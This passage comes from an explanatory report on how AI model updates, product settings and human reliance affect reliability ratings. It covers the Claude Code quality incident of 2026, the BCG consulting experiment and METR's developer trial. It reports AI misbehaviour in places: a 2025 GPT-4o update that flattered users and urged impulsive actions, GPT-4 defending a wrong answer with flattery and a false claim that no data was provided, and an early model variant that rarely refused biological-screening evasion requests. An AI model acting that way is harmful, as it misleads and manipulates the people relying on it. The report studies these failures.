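| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that stays on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which version each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
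| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Developers recorded new products and prices more carefully than changes in how existing products behaved. Abraham and Bucknall report both three and four as the number of developers that document such changes. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated model version the chatbot was using.

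Developers often deliberately move a general model name to a new model. Over 19 months, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases documented in its public change log. These updates were not strictly silent, but a customer who did not read the log could easily have missed them.

The survey covers disclosure, so it can't show how often models change secretly or how much harm those changes do. Its hardest requirement is independent proof that the model in use is the one the developer evaluated. Most shops don't need that much, and could accept the developer's word and test the model on their own cases. But the terms of service of six of the nine developers are an obstacle to testing by outsiders, because they either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

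Abraham and Bucknall propose a rule with three triggers. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable change in behavior would require updated documents, and a change to surrounding parts such as safety filters would require a public log entry. This would give customers much better notice of changes. But the thresholds are illustrative, and a developer could learn to keep a model's scores steady on the official tests while its behavior changed elsewhere.

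### Fixed version names

The strongest reply to worries about updates is that customers can often avoid them by pinning, which means requesting a specific version of a model. For example, a shop can request "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", the version of August 6, 2024, instead of the general name GPT-4o. It can then test a newer version and switch when it is ready. If the dated name always refers to the same model, the shop's old trial still describes the model it is using, and a rating can go out of date only if the requests or the software around the model change.

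*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that this version of GPT-4o changed between May and June 2026. In Liu's experiment, an agent tried different ways of answering questions, GPT-4o judged which answers were better, and the agent then used the winning approaches more often. Liu measured how far habits learned on text questions carried over to questions about visual tasks, on a scale where 0 means not at all and anything above about 0.5 is substantial. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update.

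Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could instead have caused the result by supplying a different model or failing to pass on the judge's decisions. Eight results of exactly zero look more like a fault than a change in how the model judges, and elsewhere Liu excludes another set of zeros from GPT-4o as a data error. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, under the same version name, the effect was back at about its May level. Liu describes this in one place as a completed replication through OpenAI's official service, but writes in another that nobody had attempted one. Liu's report is weak evidence that OpenAI changed a model under a fixed name, but it is a good reason to rerun a few tests on a pinned model now and then.

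However, pinning may keep only the model unchanged. A provider can still change the instructions, safety filters or other software around it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in spring 2026. Stronger guarantees are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later check that the deployment is identical.

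### Tests that can block an update

A customer can also decide in advance what an update must not break. Chishti and colleagues propose that each company write down its requirements, group its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and adopt a new version only if it passes in every group. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time, and never fail a security test. The company would reject a new version that writes better code on average but sometimes formats data incorrectly.

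The refund shop could require the correct decision on at least 95% of disputed orders, no duplicate payments, and output that its payment software can always read. These requirements would have caught the change in GPT-4's code formatting at once. They might also have blocked the update in the worked example, if the 40 regressions were mostly large refunds.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, but structured data caused more problems. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and another wrapped its results in extra information. These failures would not have stood out in an overall score. The trial was small and manual, and it compared models of different sizes as well as successive versions. A database function from Claude Sonnet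 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the model, but they also saw identical prompts pass and fail in different runs, so ordinary variation could explain the new failure.

The same variation makes it difficult to set the pass mark. A new version with a 99.9% chance of getting each of 1,000 test requests right will fail at least one 63% of the time, so a team that required a perfect score would usually reject a very good model. A looser limit is informative only with many tests in each group, for the same reasons as with the reactor software. It seems sensible to rerun each failed request several times and keep the strictest limits for the errors that do the most harm.

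Testing a model before release can also get a regression fixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model for risks of biological misuse. With the separate safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in the same kind of test. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the regression.

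A customer's test can block an update only if the old version remains available. If the shop requests the model by a general name instead of a specific version, the new model may already be deciding refunds when the tests fail. The shop can then only switch to a pinned version, if there is one, or give the work back to its staff.

### When the old version disappears

Providers eventually withdraw even pinned versions. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 and withdrew it from its own service on April 20, 2026, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10, giving customers who could move there another 143 days. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Amazon kept it for another 11 months. Moving to another host may change the filters or other software around the model, so the shop should repeat its tests there too.

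Once the old version is retired, the shop also can't send risky requests back to it. Before then, the shop can find out which requests the new version gets wrong that the old one got right, then either change its instructions to the model or route those requests to an employee. If neither works, it can try a different developer's model, which will have its own regressions.

An open-weight model avoids the deadline, because a company that has downloaded the file can keep using it for as long as it has suitable computers. This is attractive for a narrow job that the model already does well, but refusing updates also means missing their improvements. In the worked example, a shop that kept the old version to protect 40 correct decisions would give up 80 others.

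## Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, changes to the software around Anthropic's models worsened the results that users got from Claude Code. This agent connects a Claude model to a programmer's files and tools so that it can read and edit code and run tests. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that heavy users were complaining that Claude Code ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

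### Three changes in seven weeks

| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | Repeated loss of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up customers' allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic made medium the default, told users about the change in a dialog box, and let them switch back. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic restored high effort after users complained that Claude Code seemed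 less intelligent.

The March 26 change contained a programming error. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the session record, so the model can see later why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches recent sessions so that the next request takes less processing, but it clears a session from the cache after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the servers had to process the whole session again. Anthropic meant to reduce that work by deleting the old reasoning once, but the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted.

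Claude then kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless for those sessions, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The April 16 instruction was meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave no figure for any other loss in the incident, including the loss from the caching error, which may well have done more damage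 to the people it affected.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. The changes affected different people at different times. A programmer who had chosen high effort would not have noticed the new default, and one who finished each session in a single sitting would not have encountered the caching error. From March 26 to April 7, some users had both problems at once. None of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16, so a programmer who installed the fix and tried to reproduce the problem then would probably have failed.

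Many employees were not using the public version of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments also hid the caching error, one of them in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human review, automated review and several kinds of software test. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had its own models review the same code, and Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

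Anthropic describes long-idle sessions as a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open at the time. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. The harm therefore depended on each user's operational profile. A programmer who seldom resumed an old session might have noticed nothing, and a benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would have missed the error. A coding session builds up a history that can itself go wrong. The reactor software at Sizewell B avoids this problem because operators normally reset it between demands.

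Small losses are also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a team would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number. A daily check of 50 tasks has a standard error of almost six points, which is too large to reliably detect a three-point loss.

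### One programmer's logs

Some users collected their own evidence. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze 6,852 session files from four programming projects, covering January 30 to April 1. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or changing a file.

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
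|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude had clearly begun to read far less before each edit on these projects. The user's mood can't easily explain a drop this large, and it appeared in real work of a kind that Anthropic's evaluations had not reproduced.

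The logs are much weaker evidence about the cause. The symptoms match the three causes Anthropic identified, but most of the dates do not. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The data cover only a week of the caching error and end before the instruction of April 16. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim in the analysis, but finds that the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes.

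The analysis had linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. In *Issue* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of the analysis, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that this change affected only the display. He thought a drop in reasoning could have come from the lower default effort, or from a feature that arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and let the model decide how long to think. But the analysis's author reported turning that feature off and setting effort to maximum. If so, neither setting explains the decline on these projects.

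The work had also changed. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last, though the periods were almost equally long. Benvanik had gone from running at most three sessions at a time to as many as ten or more, across more projects. Newer projects might need less reading, or the sessions might have interfered with each other. A script that stopped Claude from quitting early caught 173 violations, compared with none before March 8, but this means little because benvanik wrote the script in response to the problem. None of these figures directly measures how much of the code was wrong.

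In the same discussion, several people who split their work into small, planned steps had noticed no decline, and one user reported that turning off the adaptive feature restored the old performance. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with a product whose behavior depended heavily on how each person used it.

### What the rating has to describe

InfoQ reports that the incident did not change the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or affect the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the models. Anyone who rated Opus 4.6 through the API in February would probably have got the same figure in April. At that time, programmers using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code were getting worse work, and pinning the model's version would not have helped them.

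Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had chosen a default effort setting for speed, expecting it to make Claude Code slightly less capable. Both can be true only if "model" excludes the effort setting. An engineer can reasonably use the word that way, but the customer gets the model and the setting together.

Ratings should therefore cover the whole product: the model, its settings, its instructions, its handling of memory and the program that runs it. Some public comparisons already do this. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard lists the agent program, its version and its effort setting beside each model. On one measure, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scores 39.8 in Kimi CLI and 28.1 in Claude Code, both at high effort. Princeton University's *Claude Code* page also gives scores for the program paired with particular models.

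A single sentence of instructions can greatly change how a model codes. In November 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5.2, which recommends telling the model that it owns and maintains the code. In Anthropic's small coding tests, this raised the share of runs in which the model merged duplicated code from under 10% to about 75%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the programmer wanted, but a test run without the sentence would poorly predict how the product behaves with it.

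The model named in a Claude Code session may not do all the work. InfoQ cites Reddit users who found that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. A reliability rating for Opus would not cover the tasks Haiku did.

The refund shop has some protection if it builds its own system on the API, since it can keep the effort setting fixed and write the instructions itself. But its own changes can cause the same trouble. A manager might tell the system to keep replies under 50 words for the customers' sake, and the limit could also change how it handles a disputed order. The shop's .997 came from a trial with the old instructions, so it may no longer apply.

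### Two failures in 2025

Two earlier incidents had causes elsewhere in the product. In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes may have weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

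OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It finished the release on April 25, without announcing it prominently, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The update might have raised a rating based on users' approval. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

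Anthropic's trouble that summer came from the computers that run its models. According to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Anthropic says it does not change a released model's weights without a new version number. But Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in August and September that made unchanged models worse. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, an error in the compiler that translates code for the hardware, could make the system discard the most probable next word.

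This time the API was affected too, as Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) confirms. A customer's results also depended on where the model ran. At its peak, the routing fault affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their next messages were likely to go there too. So a rating may need to name the host as well as the model and its settings.

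Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things went wrong. After the incident, the company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live service. Those measures did not prevent the problems of 2026, but tests of the servers cannot be expected to find an error in how Claude Code handles its memory.

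### Repairs, and what they could not undo

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code and to improve its automated code review. It also promised to test every change to the instructions on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality, after a trial period. It reset customers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. These remedies fit the causes well, but using the public version might not have exposed the caching error, because one of the experiments hid the error in that version too.

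There is a good case that the system worked. Users reported the problems, and Anthropic found three causes, reversed them all and published dates and details that outsiders would have struggled to obtain. It withdrew the writing instruction after four days. A central provider can also fix its product for everyone at once, which is much harder when each customer runs its own software.

The lower default lasted 34 days and the caching error 15, and customers had little information during that time. Some told Fortune that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning during an incident as well as an explanation weeks later. A commenter quoted by InfoQ asked that Anthropic at least tell users when it changes the instructions. Such notices would take little effort and would give customers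 a reason to rerun their tests on the day of a change.

Restoring the old settings also did not fix the code that programmers had accepted in the meantime. Someone who reads each edit may notice within an hour that Claude has become forgetful. One of the Reddit users warned that in an automated process, the same decline can stay hidden until "3 tasks downstream". A refund shop at level 5 would have an employee looking at each payment when the errors began, while a shop at level 7 might not learn of them until its accountant found them.

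## Consultants using GPT-4 at Boston Consulting Group

At level 5, an employee approves each refund before the money goes out, which protects the shop only if the employee notices the wrong ones. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), skilled consultants worked on a business case with an AI model whose first answer was plausible but wrong. They reached the wrong conclusion more often than colleagues who had no AI, yet graders found their reports more coherent.

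Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a working paper on this experiment. The final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The frontier divides tasks on which AI improves people's work from tasks on which it makes their work worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The frontier differs from jagged capability, which concerns the AI alone, because a system that fails at a task does little harm if its users notice and do the work themselves.

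The idea spread quickly. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence". Gans uses the same term and cites the consulting experiment as the most direct evidence of the pattern.

### The two assignments

The 758 consultants who took part in May and June 2023 were mostly early in their careers. The study used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, which is far weaker than today's leading models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 385 of the consultants a product to develop and the other 373 a brand analysis. Everyone first completed a similar assignment without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. BCG rewarded quality more than speed. It named the top 20% to their supervisors and denied the bottom 5% a form of recognition that counts toward annual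 bonuses.

The product developers had 90 minutes to plan a new shoe for a neglected market or sport. Their 18 tasks included listing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, inventing slogans and drafting a press release.

The brand analysts had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of Kleding, an invented clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had to write 500 to 750 words recommending which brand the company should invest in to increase its revenue and suggesting how to improve that brand. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. As a hypothetical example, a brand's sales might be growing fastest only because its stores were clearing old stock at a discount. GPT-4 tended to miss the crucial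 details in the Kleding notes when someone simply pasted in the instructions and files.

### Better product plans, worse brand advice

Consultants without AI finished 82% of the product tasks. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more, or about 92%, and reached the last task 25.1% sooner. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average grade was 32% higher with GPT-4, about 5.8 compared with 4.4. Reviews such as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) give an older figure of 40% for this increase, from the working paper.

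The brand analysis went the other way:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average coherence rating, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 were wrong 35% of the time, more than twice as often as the consultants without it. Their accuracy was 19 percentage points lower, or 23% lower in relative terms, so both numbers appear in accounts of the experiment.

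Errors doubled in the brand analysis even though a human was in the loop throughout. GPT-4 could suggest a brand, but the consultant made the decision, which corresponds to level 4 or lower on the ten-point scale of the 2000 model. A designer might expect a bad suggestion to do little harm at that level, since a person can always reject it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise advised people in 2024 to watch for AI's jagged edges and keep a human in the loop.

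The consultants were still useful as a check. About 65% of those with GPT-4 chose the right brand, although simple prompting led to the wrong one. Some may have got a better answer by asking better questions, while others probably trusted their own reading of the interviews. Their judgment prevented many errors, but BCG would have received better advice on this case if nobody had used GPT-4.

Using only the best people would not have solved the problem either. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that GPT-4 also lowered performance on the brand analysis by 17% among consultants who had done best on the earlier assignment.

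The two assignments also called for opposite approaches to GPT-4's output. On the product tasks, consultants who changed GPT-4's draft the most tended to get the lowest marks, so leaving the draft alone seemed best, whereas the brand analysis required them to challenge what GPT-4 wrote. A single rule for supervising GPT-4 in all consulting work would have been wrong for one of the two assignments.

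### Wrong answers that read well

Business school students and BCG consultants who had not taken part in the study graded the brand recommendations for coherence, meaning how clear, persuasive and well supported they were. Nobody told the graders which brand was right.

GPT-4 raised these ratings even when the recommendation was wrong. Of the 105 people who chose the wrong brand, the 20 without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. After adjusting for differences between participants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 added about 1.8 points for those without the overview and 1.4 for those with it. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 therefore scored around 7, higher than the 6.0 average for right ones written without AI.

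These estimates could easily be off by a point or more, because the comparison group had only 20 people. The direction is more certain because GPT-4 also raised the ratings of right answers and of the whole sample.

A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were written could therefore have preferred the wrong ones. In the refund shop, the system might refuse a refund because the customer missed the 30-day deadline, and explain the policy perfectly. An employee who reads only the explanation will probably approve the refusal, even if the customer's messages show that a colleague had promised an extra week.

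However, the graders were assessing the argument, not trying to find the right brand. A reviewer with the spreadsheet, the interview notes and enough time might have caught many of the errors. The ratings are good evidence that clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy, but they do not measure how often a reviewer would approve a wrong answer.

The marks for the product tasks are also somewhat doubtful. If GPT-4 can make a wrong recommendation look better, it may also have made ordinary shoe ideas look good, and there was no right answer to compare them with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes, which made almost no difference. Students of product and industrial design with experience in footwear also regraded all 18 tasks and found an even larger gain than the first graders had. But when such specialists rated shoe ideas one at a time,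 for creativity alone, the gain was only 12% to 14%. A smaller figure is not surprising, since creativity is only one part of quality. The improvement was probably real, though presentation may account for some of the original 32%.

Candelon and colleagues found that the ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those of consultants without it. Marks for individual reports also did not measure this drawback for BCG as a whole, because a grader who read one good plan for a shoe could not tell that many other consultants had proposed something similar.

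### When consultants questioned the answer

The platform that gave consultants access to GPT-4 also recorded their conversations. Some of the same researchers later studied what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's brand recommendation. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes their analysis of 72 consultants who tried to check the answer within the chat.

GPT-4 usually kept its recommendation and added more statistics to support it. If the consultant pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances that it was trying, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. In one reply, GPT-4 apologized for the confusion and said the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data.

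*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the study's total as 244 consultants, which matches the number who had GPT-4 for the brand analysis. If these are the same consultants, only about 30% tried to check the answer by questioning GPT-4. Others may have gone back to the interview notes, which the chat records would not show.

This study helps explain why some consultants failed to correct the error, but Walsh does not say how many of the 72 changed their minds or chose the right brand, so it is unclear how much the arguments themselves added to the harm. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that GPT-4 was imitating what people do when asked to justify an answer, and that the model was old. The researchers' advice is still sensible. They recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticize the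 answer.

Downes also doubts that the brand case has one correct answer. If several brands were defensible, GPT-4 would have changed the consultants' answers without necessarily making them worse. But nearly 85% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand out of three, which suggests that the evidence clearly favored it. Their agreement means less because they work for the firm that wrote the case and may have learned to read such cases the same way.

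### Why training may have made things worse

The overview was a course of about 30 minutes, with written guidance, a worked example and practice. According to Candelon and colleagues, it warned the brand analysts not to rely heavily on GPT-4 for this kind of problem and showed them an example of GPT-4 reasoning incorrectly. Those who took the course were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who used GPT-4 without the course.

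Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The training may also have taught them to hand over more of the work. Its warning was general, so participants could not learn from it that GPT-4's answer about Kleding was wrong. They also practiced on the assignment they had just completed, and if GPT-4 handled that one well, the practice could have outweighed the warning. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

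Training may not have reduced accuracy. The *p*-value for the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was between .08 and .10, depending on the adjustments. If training had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 8 to 10 of every 100 such experiments. Candelon and colleagues wrote that trained consultants did "considerably worse," which is accurate for the sample but makes the effect sound more certain than it is.

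A simple 95% interval for the difference, which is more useful than the *p*-value, runs from about 1 point more accurate with training to 22 points less accurate. The experiment therefore does not settle whether the training reduced accuracy, but it is strong evidence against a large benefit. Trained consultants were clearly less accurate than those without AI, by 24.5 points.

The evidence that the course made people work faster is stronger. Trained consultants finished the brand analysis almost five minutes sooner than untrained GPT-4 users, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .02, and lower after adjustments). They had more than half of their hour left, so lack of time does not explain their errors. On the product tasks, the same kind of training slightly improved quality, from 5.7 to 5.9. This pattern would result if training encouraged people to make fuller use of GPT-4,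 since that would help on tasks the model did well and hurt on the others.

### A case built to defeat GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues set out to design a case that consultants would solve and GPT-4 would not, at least without a good deal of guidance. They started from the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews, and pretested and revised both assignments until each fell on the intended side of the frontier. Because GPT-4 was meant to fail on this case, the new evidence is about how people responded to its failure.

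This makes the experiment almost useless for estimating how often such failures occur in consulting. If a consultant used GPT-4 for 1,000 tasks, a 19-point loss of accuracy on those like the brand case would cause about two extra errors if they made up 1% of the total, and about 38 if they made up 20%. The experiment provides no evidence for one share over the other. Counting 18 successful tasks against one failure doesn't help, because the researchers chose both assignments, and the 18 tasks were all steps in launching a single product.

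A single brand case also can't show how much the loss would vary from one misleading answer to another. Consultants might easily reject a recommendation that contradicted the spreadsheet, but almost never reject one that took specialist knowledge to refute. The experiment shows that relying on AI can cause serious harm even among capable people with good reasons to be careful, but the 19-point loss applies only to the Kleding case.

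The claim that the two tasks seemed equally hard to people rests mainly on how the researchers designed them. The scores cannot confirm this, because one task was marked out of 10 and the other had a right answer. The researchers did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail in their preregistration, a public plan filed before the experiment. The frontier is therefore more an interpretation of the results than a prediction they confirmed. The comparison between people with and without GPT-4 is unaffected, because it depends on random assignment.

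The brand analysis itself is a clearer example of unevenness. GPT-4 helped consultants write a persuasive note but led many of them to choose the wrong brand in the same assignment. A rating for "brand analysis" based on the quality of the writing would have missed the error that mattered most to the client.

### What the consultants believed

The experiment does not measure calibration, because nobody asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to be right about Kleding. An earlier survey covered their familiarity with AI, how often they used ChatGPT and whether they thought their jobs could be automated, but none of these answers gives a level of confidence to compare with the actual success rate.

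Consultants could have made the same mistake for different reasons. One may have thought GPT-4 was almost always right. Another may have had doubts but wanted to finish early. A third may have let GPT-4 summarize the interviews and never seen the crucial details. Candelon and colleagues report that many participants said afterwards they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing, which supports the first explanation. But these were informal conversations, and people may remember an answer as more convincing if they accepted it.

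*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) states without qualification that over-reliance caused the failures. This is a reasonable description of the consultants' behavior. They were free to ignore GPT-4 and would probably have done as well as the group without it if they had, so their reliance was misplaced on this case, whatever they believed. But the choice of remedy also depends on whether they overestimated GPT-4. Better information about reliability could help someone who trusts the model too much, but would do little for someone who already has doubts and doesn't check.

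### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the brand case with a newer model. BCG's second large experiment instead tested whether AI could help consultants do work beyond their own skills (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*). They attempted three data-science tasks, one of which was to judge whether statistical results from ChatGPT were meaningful. On a coding task, consultants with AI scored 86% of the data scientists' benchmark, 49 points more than those without it, according to BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities*. This result does not show what happens when people who can solve a problem themselves receive a wrong answer from AI.

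Today's leading models would probably choose the right brand from the same files. Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has broadly overtaken human experts on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and the brand case is one of these. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 business cases. The best model scored above 87%, and one family of models gained about 23 percentage points in two years. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all the leading models.

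These results make it likely that cases like Kleding's have become rarer, but they don't establish how often a user would meet one. A consultant usually works with one model, which will fail on some questions that its competitors get right. The scores also include partial credit, so an answer that recommended the wrong brand could still earn a respectable mark for sensible suggestions. No people took part, so we can't tell from the scores whether users would notice the remaining mistakes.

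Repeating the BCG experiment would now require a new case, because users would have no error to catch if the current model gave the right answer about Kleding. Researchers would have to find a realistic problem that consultants can solve and the model gets wrong on a first attempt. If they recorded how many ordinary cases they tried before finding one, they could also estimate how common such problems are, which the original experiment could not do.

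## Developers and lawyers who misjudged AI's help

The consulting experiment did not record how reliable the consultants thought GPT-4 was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring this in a trial that timed programmers' work and asked them, before and after, how much time AI saved them. The programmers expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had, but it had made them slower.

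### Programmers who thought they had saved time

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for new work.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two Claude models that were among the best available in early 2025. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the answers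 work out like this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

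The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. That difference is hard to learn from experience because a developer does each task only once. Someone who fixes a bug in 120 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it.

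Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the AI and reviewed its output, and they spent slightly more of their time idle. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which might have made it seem quicker, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

Misjudging the time saved is different from misjudging which answers are correct. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They evidently noticed many bad suggestions, and dealing with those took time. In a refund shop, a manager who overestimates the time saved wastes some wages, while staff who overestimate the system's accuracy pay the wrong customers.

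### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result is firm, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

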